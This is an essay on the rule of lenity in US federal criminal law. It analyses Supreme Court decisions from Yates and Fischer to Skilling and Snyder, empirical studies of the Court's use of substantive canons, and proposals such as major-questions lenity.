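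The next year, in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the justices disagreed about the word "and" in a list of criminal-history conditions that determines who can avoid a mandatory minimum sentence. Kagan, again writing for the majority, accepted that the grammar allowed two readings but thought that only one made sense in context, so lenity did not apply. Gorsuch, Sotomayor and Jackson dissented.

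Longer sentences were at stake in the Supreme Court's *Hewitt v. United States* (2025). Tony Hewitt and two other men had robbed banks with guns. Under the law at the time, the first firearm count carried at least five years and each further count at least another twenty-five, and each man was originally sentenced to more than 325 years. In 2018 Congress reduced the minimum to five years a count for first offenders like these. It applied the change to older offences "if a sentence for the offense has not been imposed" by the date of the new law. Courts had sentenced the three men before that date but later set the sentences aside. The trial court then applied the old law again and gave each man at least 130 years, including 105 for the firearm counts.

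The Court held, by five votes to four, that the new law applied. Jackson's opinion relied on the tense of the verb. She reasoned that an athlete may call herself an Olympic champion if a gold medal "has been awarded" to her, but not after the committee has taken it back. Similarly, a sentence that a court has cancelled no longer counts as one that "has been imposed". Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, replied that these men had received sentences twice before 2018, though he conceded that the grammar might leave some room for either reading. The government agreed with the prisoners, so the Court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side.

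Five justices had thus adopted the lenient reading of a sentencing law, over four dissents, without relying on lenity. Hamilton finds this somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that an opinion based on plain text is less persuasive if it also invokes a rule for unclear text. Gorsuch had accepted that weakness in *Bittner*, and it may be why three of his colleagues did not join his discussion of lenity. In December 2025 Harawa was still urging the Court to decide when the rule applies.

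### A judge who is 70 percent sure

The competing triggers are easier to compare with numbers, though courts do not use any. Suppose the judge in the ferry case has considered the text, the canons and the committee report, and is 70 percent confident in the government's reading, under which the statute bans every knife. The outcome for the passenger then depends on the rule the judge applies. The table shows the result at that confidence level and two others, with 90 percent representing the absence of reasonable doubt.

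| Judge's confidence in the government's reading | The better reading prevails | Ambiguity must be grievous | 90 percent confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 percent | Government wins | Passenger wins | Passenger wins |
| 70 percent | Government wins | Government wins | Passenger wins |
| 95 percent | Government wins | Government wins | Government wins |

If the judge is 70 percent sure of the harsher reading, the passenger loses under a rule that the better reading prevails. She also loses if ambiguity must be grievous, because a judge who is 70 percent sure is doing more than guessing. She wins only if the judge must be 90 percent sure.

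The table also shows how little the grievous standard adds. Suppose a judge is "guessing" whenever her confidence in the reading against the passenger is between 45 and 55 percent. Below 50 percent, the passenger would have won without lenity because the reading in her favor was better. The rule therefore changes the result only between 50 and 55 percent, while a requirement of 90 percent confidence changes it from 50 to 90 percent. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh were arguing mostly about this difference, which explains how both can claim to support the rule of lenity.

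If the judge's estimates are accurate, the government's reading will be correct in seventy of a hundred cases like this one, and the 90 percent rule will produce the wrong reading in all seventy. The lower thresholds will produce the wrong reading in the other thirty, and people will go to prison for something the legislature did not make a crime. Whether the seventy errors are worse than the thirty is a value judgment. Gorsuch in effect answers that the government can go back to Congress and ask for a clearer law, so it should bear the consequences of the ambiguity.

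### The lack of a measure

Kavanaugh's practical objection is strong. In *Fixing Statutory Interpretation*, a 2016 essay from his time as an appeals judge, he wrote that he treated a statute as clear if one reading was ahead by about 65 to 35, and that some of his colleagues seemed to want about 90 to 10. The ferry passenger would lose before Kavanaugh and win before those colleagues, even if they all agreed about the words, the evidence and the probability that the government was right. They would differ only over how much doubt makes a statute "ambiguous", and no statute or precedent gives a figure for that. Judges also disagree about whether lenity binds them. In a survey of 42 federal appeals judges that Hamilton cites, 13 regarded it as a mandatory rule.

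But "grievous" is no easier to measure. The Fifth Circuit admitted that its precise meaning "is not entirely clear", and quoted a 1985 opinion by Scalia, then an appeals judge, which dismissed the phrase as "little more than atmospherics". A strict trigger does mean that fewer cases depend on how a judge defines ambiguity, because few cases come close to a tie. But it also means that the government wins every case in which the doubt is real but somewhat smaller, and abolishing the rule would produce equally consistent results.

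Courts also do not usually give up a standard because it lacks a number. They have never assigned a percentage to reasonable doubt about the facts, and two juries could hear the same evidence and disagree. Yet hardly anyone concludes that juries should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. The comparison is imperfect because a verdict affects one defendant, while a ruling on a statute's meaning is supposed to be the same for everybody, which makes inconsistency more serious. That is a reason for the Supreme Court to pick a threshold and explain it, but it does not show that the threshold should be close to even odds.

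### Doubt about the law and doubt about the facts

*Wooden* left open who should decide whether earlier crimes happened on different occasions, and judges had been deciding it at sentencing. *Erlinger v. United States* (2024) concerned a man whose fifteen-year sentence for having a gun rested on burglaries he had committed within days of one another, decades before. The Supreme Court, in another opinion by Gorsuch, held that the Constitution entitled him to have a jury decide the question unanimously and beyond a reasonable doubt.

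Consider again the two drug sales an hour apart. If a third conviction is not in dispute, the jury now has to weigh the time, the place and the similarity of the sales, and a juror who cannot decide whether they were one occasion or two should vote for the defendant. Much of the doubt that Gorsuch had wanted lenity to resolve therefore now helps defendants by another route. But this works only for doubt about how the word "occasion" applies to particular events. In *Wooden* itself the main dispute was over what the word means, since the government argued that an occasion lasts only as long as it takes to complete an offence. Judges still decide questions of that kind, and they do not have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. (German courts draw the line in the same place, confining the maxim *in dubio pro reo*, "when in doubt, for the accused", to doubt about facts.)

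A defendant is guilty only if the statute means what the government says it means and he did what the government says he did. Suppose a judge is 90 percent confident about the law and a jury is 95 percent confident about the facts. If the two are independent, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent; otherwise, it is between 85 and 90 percent. If the judge is 70 percent confident, as in the ferry case, the same calculation gives 66.5 percent. Even if every jury did its job properly, about one in three of the people convicted in such cases would have committed no crime.

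Courts do not make this calculation, and the way they divide work between judge and jury more or less prevents anyone from combining the two estimates. The jurors must accept the judge's instruction on the statute's meaning as settled, and they never learn that the judge had doubts about it.

It would also be odd for a statute's meaning to vary with the evidence, and people could not plan around such a law. If courts multiplied the probabilities, the ferry statute might ban pocketknives for a passenger whom ten witnesses saw with one but permit them for a passenger whom only two saw with one.

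This justifies deciding the law separately, but it does not settle how confident a judge should be. Gary Lawson, in *Proving the Law* (1992), noted that lawyers have elaborate rules about how much proof a claim of fact requires and almost none for a claim about what the law is. He argued that legal claims need a standard of proof just as factual ones do. A judge who adopts the best reading is already applying a standard, and it can be very low. If the judge gives a statute's three possible readings probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the best one is more likely to be wrong than right. On this view, lenity is a standard of proof for the government's claims about criminal law, and Kavanaugh's preference for the best reading needs a defence as much as Gorsuch's reasonable doubt does. The separation of judge and jury does not rule out a high standard, since a judge could apply one to the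 law without knowing anything about the evidence.

Nam instead proposes treating lenity as an excuse rather than a way of reading statutes. Criminal law already excuses some people who have done what a statute forbids, such as those who acted under duress, without changing what the statute means. A court that took this approach in the ferry case would announce the reading it thought best, that the law bans every knife. It would then acquit the passenger because the law had been too unclear to blame her for breaking it. The next passenger with a pocketknife would have no such excuse, since the first decision would have removed the doubt.

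With an excuse, the court does not have to adopt a reading it thinks is probably wrong, and the seventy misread statutes in the earlier calculation disappear. If the purpose of lenity is fair notice, an excuse seems to be enough. But if the purpose is legislative supremacy, an excuse protects only the first defendant. Everyone after her can go to prison under a rule the legislature may not have made, because a judge was 70 percent confident that it did. Marshall would have had the same objection in 1820 if his Court had let Captain Wiltberger go and announced that the high seas included rivers from then on.

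## Yates and Fischer: narrow readings without lenity

The Supreme Court reads criminal statutes narrowly more often than not, and it usually gives a reason other than lenity, though the argument between Gorsuch and Kavanaugh might suggest that defendants usually lose when lenity does not apply. Yates and Fischer are two good examples. They concern neighbouring provisions of the criminal code from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and its auditor shredded documents. The defendant in Yates had thrown fish into the sea, and the defendant in Fischer had joined a riot.

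### A fish as a "tangible object"

John Yates captained the *Miss Katie*, a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2007 an officer boarded it, counted seventy-two red grouper below the legal size, and told Yates to bring them back to port. Yates had the fish thrown overboard instead. Section 1519 of the criminal code, enacted as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sets a maximum of twenty years in prison for anyone who destroys or conceals "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. A jury convicted Yates in 2011, and the judge sentenced him to thirty days.

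The government read "tangible object" to mean any physical thing, while Yates read it to mean something used to record or preserve information, such as a logbook or a hard drive. The trial judge took one page to side with the government, and the court of appeals took one paragraph to conclude that the phrase "unambiguously applies to fish". Because it found no ambiguity, the court of appeals did not consider lenity.

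In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for herself and three colleagues, accepted that a fish is a tangible object in the dictionary sense but thought the context called for a narrower meaning. The heading of section 1519 refers only to "records", and the provisions around it in the code are specialised, so a ban on destroying evidence of every kind would be out of place there. She also relied on two linguistic canons: a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the words around it, and a general term at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific items before it. "Tangible object" follows "record" and "document", so she took it to mean something that holds information.

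Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote in a short separate opinion. The ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?* reported that he found the statute's verbs helpful. Section 1519 also covers anyone who "makes a false entry in" one of the listed things, and he thought that phrase made no sense outside record-keeping.

Ginsburg invoked lenity only conditionally, in one paragraph near the end of her eighteen-page opinion. She wrote that if the ordinary tools of interpretation left any doubt, the Court would resolve it in Yates's favour. Alito did not rely on lenity, so this conditional use had only four votes.

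Kagan dissented in *Yates v. United States* (2015), joined by Scalia, Thomas and Justice Anthony Kennedy. Her best argument concerned another provision of the same Act, section 1512(c)(1), which punishes anyone who destroys a "record, document, or other object" to keep it out of an official proceeding. Ginsburg had argued that this provision would be superfluous if section 1519 covered every kind of object. But that argument works only if "other object" has its ordinary, broad meaning there. Ginsburg was therefore giving two quite different meanings to almost identical phrases that Congress had enacted at the same time and on the same subject.

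The history also supported Kagan. Before 2002, it was a crime to persuade someone else to destroy evidence of any kind, whether a letter or a bloody knife, but the same provision did not cover people who destroyed the evidence themselves. Congress wrote section 1519 to close that gap, and a provision that covered only documents would leave much of it open. On the language alone, the dissent seems to have the stronger argument.

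Kagan thought lenity did not apply because section 1519 was broad but unambiguous. It covers many objects, but in her view nobody could really doubt that a fish is one of them. She still thought it "a bad law", because its high maximum sentence gave prosecutors too much leverage, and she suspected that the plurality's unease about excessive punishment explained the result. She thought judges could criticize the law in lectures and articles but had to leave changing it to Congress. Scalia had argued for a strong rule of lenity in *R.L.C.*, but he could join her dissent without contradiction, since even a strong rule applies only when there is some doubt about what a statute means.

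### "Otherwise obstructs" and the Capitol riot

Section 1512(c) came before the Court again nine years later. On January 6, 2021, a crowd broke into the US Capitol and forced Congress to suspend its certification of the presidential election. Joseph Fischer, a Pennsylvania police officer, was one of those who entered. Prosecutors charged him with several offences, including one under section 1512(c)(2). The first paragraph of section 1512(c) is the ban on destroying records and objects that had troubled the Court in *Yates*. The second applies to anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Both carry up to twenty years in prison.

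The government took "otherwise" to mean "in a different way". On this reading, the first paragraph deals with evidence and the second with every other kind of obstruction, which plainly includes a riot that stops Congress from meeting. Fischer argued that "otherwise" refers back to the first paragraph, so the second covers only other ways of interfering with evidence. The trial judge dismissed the charge, following his own earlier decision, which relied partly on lenity. The court of appeals reinstated the charge because it thought the text was unambiguous.

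In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for Fischer by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts used the same two linguistic canons as Ginsburg and illustrated them with a zoo sign forbidding visitors to pet, feed, yell at or throw things at the animals "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it, but he has not broken the rule, because the examples all involve harassing the animals directly. Roberts also pointed out that the government's reading would make the first paragraph redundant and cover much of the rest of section 1512, where Congress had set different penalties for different kinds of obstruction. He held that to convict under the second paragraph, prosecutors must show that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

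Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan. She argued that the zoo sign was a poor comparison because it has a single list with a general phrase at the end, whereas section 1512(c) has two separate paragraphs, each with its own verbs and object. The first covers what someone does to a document, and the second what someone does to a proceeding. She conceded that Congress had Enron in mind and not a riot, but argued that legislators add general language because they cannot foresee everything. Kagan had made the same point about fish and crocodiles in *Yates*.

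Roberts did not rely on lenity in Fischer, and Gorsuch, the rule's main advocate on the Court, joined his opinion without writing separately. The votes in Yates and Fischer also do not follow any evident view of the rule. Of the five justices who took part in both cases, Roberts and Alito chose the narrow reading each time and Kagan chose the broad one. Thomas moved from the broad reading in Yates to the narrow one in Fischer, and Sotomayor moved from narrow to broad.

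### The argument from sweep

Besides the linguistic canons, *Yates* and *Fischer* both use the argument that the government's reading would make criminals of so many people that Congress cannot have meant it. Ginsburg objected that the government would turn section 1519 into a ban on destroying any evidence, and Roberts refused to make section 1512(c) a "one-size-fits-all" answer to obstruction. The Court has used this argument repeatedly in recent years.

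*Marinello v. United States* (2018) concerned a law against obstructing "the due administration" of the tax code. Justice Stephen Breyer observed that the law, as the government read it, could cover someone who pays a babysitter $41 a week in cash without withholding tax, or who leaves a large cash tip in a restaurant. The Court ruled seven to two that prosecutors must connect the obstruction to a particular proceeding, such as an audit.

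In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The government said he had violated the federal computer crime law, which applies to people who exceed their authorised access. Barrett, writing for six justices, replied that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as sending a personal email from a work computer. But she wrote that text, context and structure had already settled the case, so lenity was not "in play". She called the consequences "extra icing on a cake already frosted", a phrase from Kagan's dissent in *Yates*, where it described legislative history.

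*Dubin v. United States* (2023) was about a two-year mandatory sentence for identity theft. Dubin had overbilled Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient, and the bill included the patient's identification number. The Court held that the misuse of identity must be central to the fraud for the sentence to apply. Sotomayor added, "if more were needed", that the government's reading would also cover a lawyer who inflates his hours and a waiter who charges for a better steak than he served.

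This argument can be evidence of meaning. If a law, as a reader understands it, would imprison people for leaving cash tips, she has some reason to doubt her reading. But the argument can also be used to avoid applying a law whose meaning is clear, as Kagan complained in *Yates*. The opinions in *Van Buren* and *Dubin* place the argument last and call it unnecessary, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the decisions.

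### Counting the cases

Johnson (2024), in *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes*, examined all forty-three cases from the Supreme Court's 2013 to 2022 terms in which it interpreted a penal statute. He included laws that define crimes, increase a sentence, impose a civil penalty or make an immigrant deportable. He called a result "narrow" if the Court's reading was close to the narrower of those the parties proposed, which was almost always the defendant's. By that measure there were twenty-seven narrow readings and sixteen broad ones. The share of narrow readings rose from sixteen of thirty-one in the first seven terms to eleven of twelve in the last three.

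He then looked for substantive canons in the twenty-seven narrow cases, reading the opinions, briefs, and oral argument transcripts. He distinguished opinions that mention a canon in support from those that firmly rely on it. A passing reference after the Court had reached its conclusion did not count as reliance. The table gives his results for the five canons that came up most often.

| Canon | Narrow cases in which briefs or oral argument raised it | Narrow cases in which the main opinion relied on it |
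|---|---|---|
| Lenity | 21 | 0 |
| Avoiding unconstitutional vagueness | 15 | 3 |
| Avoiding other constitutional problems | 13 | 1 |
| Protecting the powers of the states | 9 | 3 |
| Requiring a guilty mental state | 5 | 3 |

Lawyers raised lenity more than any other canon, but it was the only one of the five that the Court never relied on. The main opinion mentioned it in three cases, including *Yates* and *Van Buren*. In nineteen of the twenty-seven cases, Johnson found no firm reliance on any substantive canon, and he calls these decisions "ad hoc" because their reasoning concerns only the words of one statute. (His summary table and his discussion of individual cases are inconsistent about a 2023 fraud decision. If the discussion is right, the number is eighteen.) Fifteen of the twenty-seven opinions did invoke at least one canon, if only as an afterthought.

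The strict definition of reliance greatly affects the count. In an overlapping study that Johnson discusses, Intisar Rabb found that the Court applied lenity in about a third of the cases studied between 2005 and 2017, but she included opinions in which lenity merely accompanied other reasons.

In *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017), Krishnakumar coded all 603 opinions, including concurrences and dissents, in 296 cases on statutes of every kind that the Court decided between January 2006 and the summer of 2012. She recorded a canon only if the opinion used it to support a reading, and graded the reliance as passing, partial or primary. Substantive canons appeared in 87 opinions, or 14.4 percent, and only 25 of those relied primarily on one. By comparison, 25 percent of opinions used legislative history and about 53 percent used the Court's own precedents.

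Lenity appeared in only eleven of the 603 opinions, but most of the statutes in her study were not criminal, so the figure is weak evidence of how often lenity mattered when it could have applied. Her list of opinions with primary reliance also includes *United States v. Santos* (2008), a money-laundering case in which four justices rested their reading on lenity. The Court's silence about the rule in Johnson's ten terms is therefore quite recent, and a few new justices could end it.

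Both studies look at Supreme Court cases, which don't show how courts treat criminal defendants in general. The Court chooses nearly all its cases, often because lower courts disagree, so defendants whose statutes are clear seldom reach it. Johnson warns that the mix of statutes also changes from term to term, depending on what the parties and the lower courts do. If the justices mostly choose cases in which a lower court has read a statute too broadly, they will reverse most of them, and narrow readings will be common there even if broad ones remain normal in other courts. So the 27 to 16 count doesn't mean that a defendant with an unclear statute has a 63 percent chance of winning.

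### Does lenity work unseen?

In a 2024 concurrence, Gorsuch wrote that lenity is "what's at work behind" many of the Court's narrow readings, whatever reasons the opinions give. Some evidence supports this. Experienced lawyers keep raising the rule, and justices bring it up themselves. Thomas asked about it at the argument in *Van Buren*, and Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson did in *Dubin*. In *Bittner*, three of the five justices in the majority did not join Gorsuch's passage on lenity, which shows how the rule could drop out of an opinion. Johnson suggests that other justices may have cut such passages from their drafts to keep a majority, which would leave no trace in the published opinion.

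If lenity were influencing decisions without being acknowledged, however, its effect should be clearest where the competing readings are closest. They were close in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), which concerned the sentencing law described earlier, whose list ends in "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor". One linguistic canon favoured the defendant and another the government, much as in the ferry passenger's case. Six justices chose the harsher reading and held that a conflict between canons does not automatically trigger lenity. Kagan dissented, this time arguing that lenity should at least tip the balance in the defendant's favour. That is consistent with her position in *Yates*, where she read section 1519 as having one broad meaning, whereas the statute in *Lockhart* had two distinct ones.

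*Lockhart* fits a preference for some defendants better than a hidden rule that protects all of them. Johnson notes that many of the narrow readings helped people whose conduct seemed minor for the law prosecutors had used, such as a fisherman charged under a statute about corporate fraud. Several of the broad readings involved sexual abuse, domestic violence or the regulation of guns. The pattern isn't perfect, since a narrow reading also helped a defendant charged over the Capitol riot, which few people would call minor. But a judge's sense of proportion would explain more of the pattern than lenity does.

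### Or has ordinary meaning replaced it?

The other explanation is that the opinions give the justices' actual reasons. Most of the justices are now textualists, and if dictionaries, grammar and structure give them a best reading, they never reach lenity. This would also explain why the Court relies on some substantive canons more readily than others. Johnson points out that judges start their analysis by presuming that a statute requires a guilty mental state or respects the powers of the states, and the government must then overcome the presumption, but they consider lenity last. Textual analysis also resolves vagueness less often than ambiguity, because a dictionary rarely shows where to draw a line.

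This seems right as a description of how judges write, but it is less convincing as an explanation of their results. In *Yates*, nine justices applied the same kinds of tools to the same three nouns and divided five to four. The tools also do not inherently favour defendants, so they do not explain why eleven of twelve recent readings were narrow. The selection of cases may explain some of that, and the argument from sweep probably explains some too, since it consistently favours narrow readings and appears in many of these opinions. In practice, it serves part of the purpose that Marshall assigned to strict construction.

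Krishnakumar cautions that her data show only the reasons justices give in public, not their real motives, and Johnson's data have the same limit. The public reasons still matter because lower courts follow them. An opinion about the phrase "tangible object" does not help a trial judge interpret the next unclear statute. Johnson argues that this leaves lower courts free to keep reading criminal laws broadly and encourages prosecutors to test how broadly they can apply them. Leaving out lenity also makes a defence more work, because a public defender can easily invoke lenity for any unclear statute but has to build an analysis like Ginsburg's from scratch each time.

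### Major-questions lenity

In his 2025 article, Johnson proposes to turn the argument from sweep into a rule. He models the rule on the major questions doctrine, which comes from cases about government agencies. Under that doctrine, if an agency claims that an old or general statute gives it power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance", a court will not accept the claim unless Congress clearly authorised that power. Courts require this because Congress is supposed to decide important policy questions itself.

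Johnson thinks the same reason applies to criminal law. Ginsburg wrote in *Yates* that if Congress had wanted to ban the destruction of all evidence, one would have expected "a clearer indication of that intent", and Breyer made a similar remark in *Marinello*. Johnson sees these opinions as a modest version of what he calls major-questions lenity. In the full version, if the consequences of the government's reading were important enough, the government would lose unless the statute clearly supported that reading. The court would require this clarity from the start of its analysis, so a judge could not avoid that requirement by finding the government's reading slightly better.

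Under this rule, the ferry passenger with the six-centimetre pocketknife would have a good case. The broad reading would make everyone who boards with a penknife a criminal, and a legislature that wanted this could easily have written "any knife".

Yates might still have lost. Kagan argued that Congress had spoken clearly by choosing words that cover every object. A rule that requires clarity does not settle whether a general phrase like "tangible object" clearly covers a fish or merely fails to exclude it. If courts insist on more specific wording, they make it hard for Congress to write a general ban, because a catchall phrase is meant to cover what nobody thought to list.

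Importance is also no easier to measure than ambiguity, so Kavanaugh's complaint in *Wooden* about inconsistent judges would apply here too. One test might be the number of people affected, but prosecutors and defendants would dispute that number, since a prosecutor can always promise not to charge the babysitter's employer.

Some textualists will object that the proposal is a substantive canon with a stronger effect than lenity has now. Barrett has tried to reconcile the major questions doctrine with textualism by treating it as common sense about how people delegate. A reader who knows that Congress usually makes the big decisions itself will not expect a vague phrase to delegate one. That defence may not work as well for criminal statutes. An agency uses power that Congress gave it, so it makes sense to ask how much Congress gave. In a criminal case, Congress has written the prohibition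 itself and may have chosen to make it broad. Johnson's answer is that open-ended wording also delegates power, to the prosecutors and judges who decide what it covers.

Johnson's earlier study gives a practical reason to doubt that the Court would adopt a strong clear-statement rule. Such a rule would keep the justices from reading a statute broadly when they wanted to, as six of them did in *Lockhart*.

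The proposal would also protect people unevenly. It would require clear support for a broad reading that affects millions, but might not for one that affects a handful of people, who would spend just as long in prison. Captain Wiltberger might have gone unprotected, since extending "high seas" to a Chinese river would have affected hardly anyone else.

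## McNally to Snyder: fraud and corruption statutes

Since 1987 the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed the federal fraud and corruption statutes. The oldest of them, the mail fraud statute of 1872, made it a crime to use the mail to carry out "any scheme or artifice to defraud". In 1909 Congress added the words "or for obtaining money or property by means of false or fraudulent pretenses", and in 1952 it passed a matching law for communications by wire and radio. Almost every modern fraud involves an email, a call or a letter, so the reach of these laws depends mostly on what "defraud" means.

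Fraud usually means cheating a victim out of money, but from the 1940s the lower courts also accepted cases in which nobody had lost any. An article published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, describes the case that started this, *Shushan v. United States*. An appeals court upheld the prosecution of a public official accused of taking bribes to press for city action. The court reasoned that he had cheated the public of honest administration. By the 1980s courts had applied similar reasoning to employees who betrayed their employers, officials who hid conflicts of interest, and schemes that violated privacy or corrupted elections.

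*McNally v. United States* (1987) stopped prosecutors, for a time, from using the mail fraud statute to protect citizens' right to honest government. Kentucky officials and a private associate had given an insurance company a contract to act as the state's agent and steered kickbacks from it to companies they controlled. Prosecutors did not claim that the state had overpaid for its insurance. They argued that the defendants had defrauded citizens of their right to honest government. This theory required reading "defraud" independently of the words about money or property that Congress had later added after an "or". The Court conceded that this reading was arguable but, invoking the principle behind lenity, held that the statute protected only property.

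The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* identifies two constitutional concerns behind *McNally*. A broader reading would have left the limits of the crime unclear and let federal prosecutors set standards of good government for states and towns. The Court wrote that if Congress wanted the statute to reach further, it would have to "speak more clearly than it has".

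Congress replied in 1988 with section 1346 of the criminal code, which provides that a scheme to defraud includes one "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services". The statute does not define honest services or specify who owes them to whom.

### Skilling

Prosecutors charged Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, with conspiring to deprive the company and its shareholders of his honest services by misrepresenting its finances. The questions listed in the Justice Department's *Skilling v. United States* brief included whether prosecutors had to prove that he sought some private gain and whether section 1346 was unconstitutionally vague.

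In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court narrowed section 1346 rather than striking it down. Congress had passed the section in response to *McNally* and used that decision's terms, so Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Court, took "the intangible right of honest services" to refer to the law that lower courts had developed before 1987. Parts of that law were in "considerable disarray," but most of the cases had involved bribes or kickbacks, and courts had disagreed little about those. She held that section 1346 covered only bribery and kickback schemes, because a wider reading would make it too vague.

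The government had asked for one more category, undisclosed self-dealing, which would cover an official who secretly awards a contract to his own company. Ginsburg refused because the older cases on self-dealing were fewer and less consistent, and she cited lenity in support. She also listed questions Congress would have to answer if it wanted to ban this conduct, including how large the hidden interest must be and to whom the official must disclose it.

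As Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Narrows the Honest Services Fraud Statute* points out, nobody had alleged that Skilling took side payments from a third party, so he had not committed honest-services fraud. All nine justices voted to set aside the ruling against him on this point, although JURIST's *Supreme Court limits scope of ‘honest service’ doctrine* (2010) reports that three would have struck the statute down. The decision helped him less than it helped later defendants, because the conspiracy charge also rested on securities fraud, and the court of appeals later found the error harmless and upheld the conviction.

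*Skilling More Blind Monks* argues that the majority rewrote the statute and that doing so was plainly unconstitutional. The accusation is hard to dismiss, because Section 1346 mentions neither bribes nor kickbacks, and no ordinary reader would guess that an executive who lies to his shareholders is still giving them honest services as long as nobody bribes him. Ginsburg's reading is plausible only if "honest services" refers to earlier case law, and even then her reading covers only part of that case law.

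### Official acts and property

After *Skilling*, prosecutors needed either a bribe or kickback or a loss of property, and the next disputes were about what those terms cover.

*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned a governor of Virginia who had accepted loans and gifts from a businessman seeking state help for his dietary supplement. Whether this was bribery depended on the meaning of "official act" in the federal bribery law. The government argued that setting up a meeting, contacting another official or hosting an event was enough. The Court unanimously required a formal exercise of governmental power, such as a lawsuit or a hearing, and relied mainly on the text, according to the Congressional Research Service.

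In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a mayor with traffic jams. Prosecutors called this a fraud to obtain "property", namely the lanes and the labour of the staff who managed the closure. The Court, again unanimous, accepted that the officials had abused their power but held that property must be the object of the fraud. It reasoned that deciding who may use a road is regulation, and that the staff's labour was only a by-product of the scheme.

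The Court decided two more cases, both from New York, on the same day in 2023. Joseph Percoco had left his job as an aide to the governor to run the governor's re-election campaign when he took money to help a property developer with a state agency. The trial judge told the jury that a private citizen could owe the public honest services if he dominated government business and officials relied on him because of a special relationship. In *Percoco v. United States*, the Court found this test too vague. In *Ciminelli v. United States*, a contractor had helped to rig the bidding for a state-funded development. The government argued that he had deprived the victim of information it needed to control its assets, but the Court held that such information is not property. As Johnson notes, the Court also objected that the government's theory would turn "an almost limitless variety" of deceptions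 into federal crimes when states had traditionally dealt with them through contract and tort law.

None of these four decisions rested on lenity. Johnson codes the Court as relying on the powers of the states in *Kelly* and on avoiding vagueness in *Percoco*, and as mentioning both in *McDonnell* only to support a conclusion it had already reached. In his later article, Johnson argues that the Court has split lenity into specialised canons like these. If he is right, defendants are protected unevenly, because a mayor can argue that federal prosecutors are intruding on local government, but that argument doesn't help someone charged with an offence that has always been a federal matter.

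### The mayor and the rubbish trucks

James Snyder became mayor of Portage, Indiana, in 2012 and put a friend in charge of bidding for city contracts. The friend wrote the requirements for two purchases of rubbish trucks to suit a local dealership, for instance by insisting on delivery within 150 days. The dealership won both contracts, worth about $1.1 million in total. Soon afterwards Snyder visited its owners, told them "I need money" and asked for $15,000. They gave him $13,000. He said the money was for consulting, but dealership employees testified that he had never done any. A jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to a year and nine months in prison.

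The charge came under section 666 of the criminal code, which applies to state and local officials whose governments receive federal money. Such an official commits a crime if he "corruptly" accepts anything of value "intending to be influenced or rewarded" in connection with business worth at least $5,000. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Everyone agreed that the law covers bribes, which require a deal before the official acts. They disagreed about whether it also covers gratuities, which someone gives afterwards as thanks, with no earlier deal.

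In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that section 666 does not cover gratuities. Justice Kavanaugh gave six reasons, which he said were sufficient "taken together". First, federal officials are subject to separate provisions on bribes and gratuities, and section 666 resembles the bribery provision, which also uses the word "corruptly". Second, Congress adopted this form of section 666 in 1986, replacing wording taken from the gratuities provision. Third, the government could not point to any other statute that clearly banned both bribes and gratuities in one provision. Fourth, a cabinet secretary who accepts an illegal gratuity faces up to two years in prison, so it would be odd if a school board member faced up to ten.

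Kavanaugh's last two reasons were the freedom of states and towns to make their own rules about gifts, and fair notice. The government had assured the Court that the statute did not cover harmless gifts but could not explain how to recognise one. Kavanaugh asked whether nineteen million officials were supposed to guess if a rubbish collector could accept a $100 doughnut-shop gift card, or a college professor a steak dinner. He thought Congress had included the word "rewarded" to catch an official who makes a deal beforehand and collects the money later.

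Justice Jackson, dissenting with Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the word "rewarded" plainly covered Snyder. She wrote that a reward is what the grateful owner of a lost wallet gives the person who returns it, and that nobody needs to agree on it in advance. She also answered the point about penalties well. Everyone accepted that the 1984 version of section 666 covered gratuities, and it already had the ten-year maximum that Kavanaugh found inexplicable. Congress had called its 1986 changes "technical and minor", which would be an odd description of legalising a whole class of payments.

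Jackson was less worried that the statute would criminalize small gifts such as doughnuts, because it contains the word "corruptly". She thought this word probably required prosecutors to prove that the official knew he was doing wrong, which would protect anyone honestly unsure about a gift card. Kavanaugh had preferred a similar protection to lenity in *Wooden*, but in *Snyder* he chose the narrow reading instead.

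Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote in a short concurrence that lenity was at work behind the Court's decisions. He thought Kavanaugh's reasons showed only a reasonable doubt about whether section 666 covered Snyder, and reasonable doubt was the test for lenity that Gorsuch had proposed in *Wooden*. He called "fair notice" one of lenity's "masks".

This describes *Snyder* better than most of the Court's narrow readings. Four of Kavanaugh's reasons are evidence of what Congress enacted. The argument about local rules is only partly evidence of that, and fair notice is not, since a legislature can write a broad statute that gives poor warning. He also quoted an earlier decision about gifts to federal officials, which said that a statute that could be read as "either a meat axe or a scalpel" should be read as a scalpel. That comes very close to a rule of lenity for corruption laws. The decision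 helps white-collar defence lawyers, but even some of them disliked its method. *Key Takeaways from Snyder v. United States* (2024), a note by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a firm that does such work, criticises its "policy-first, text-last approach".

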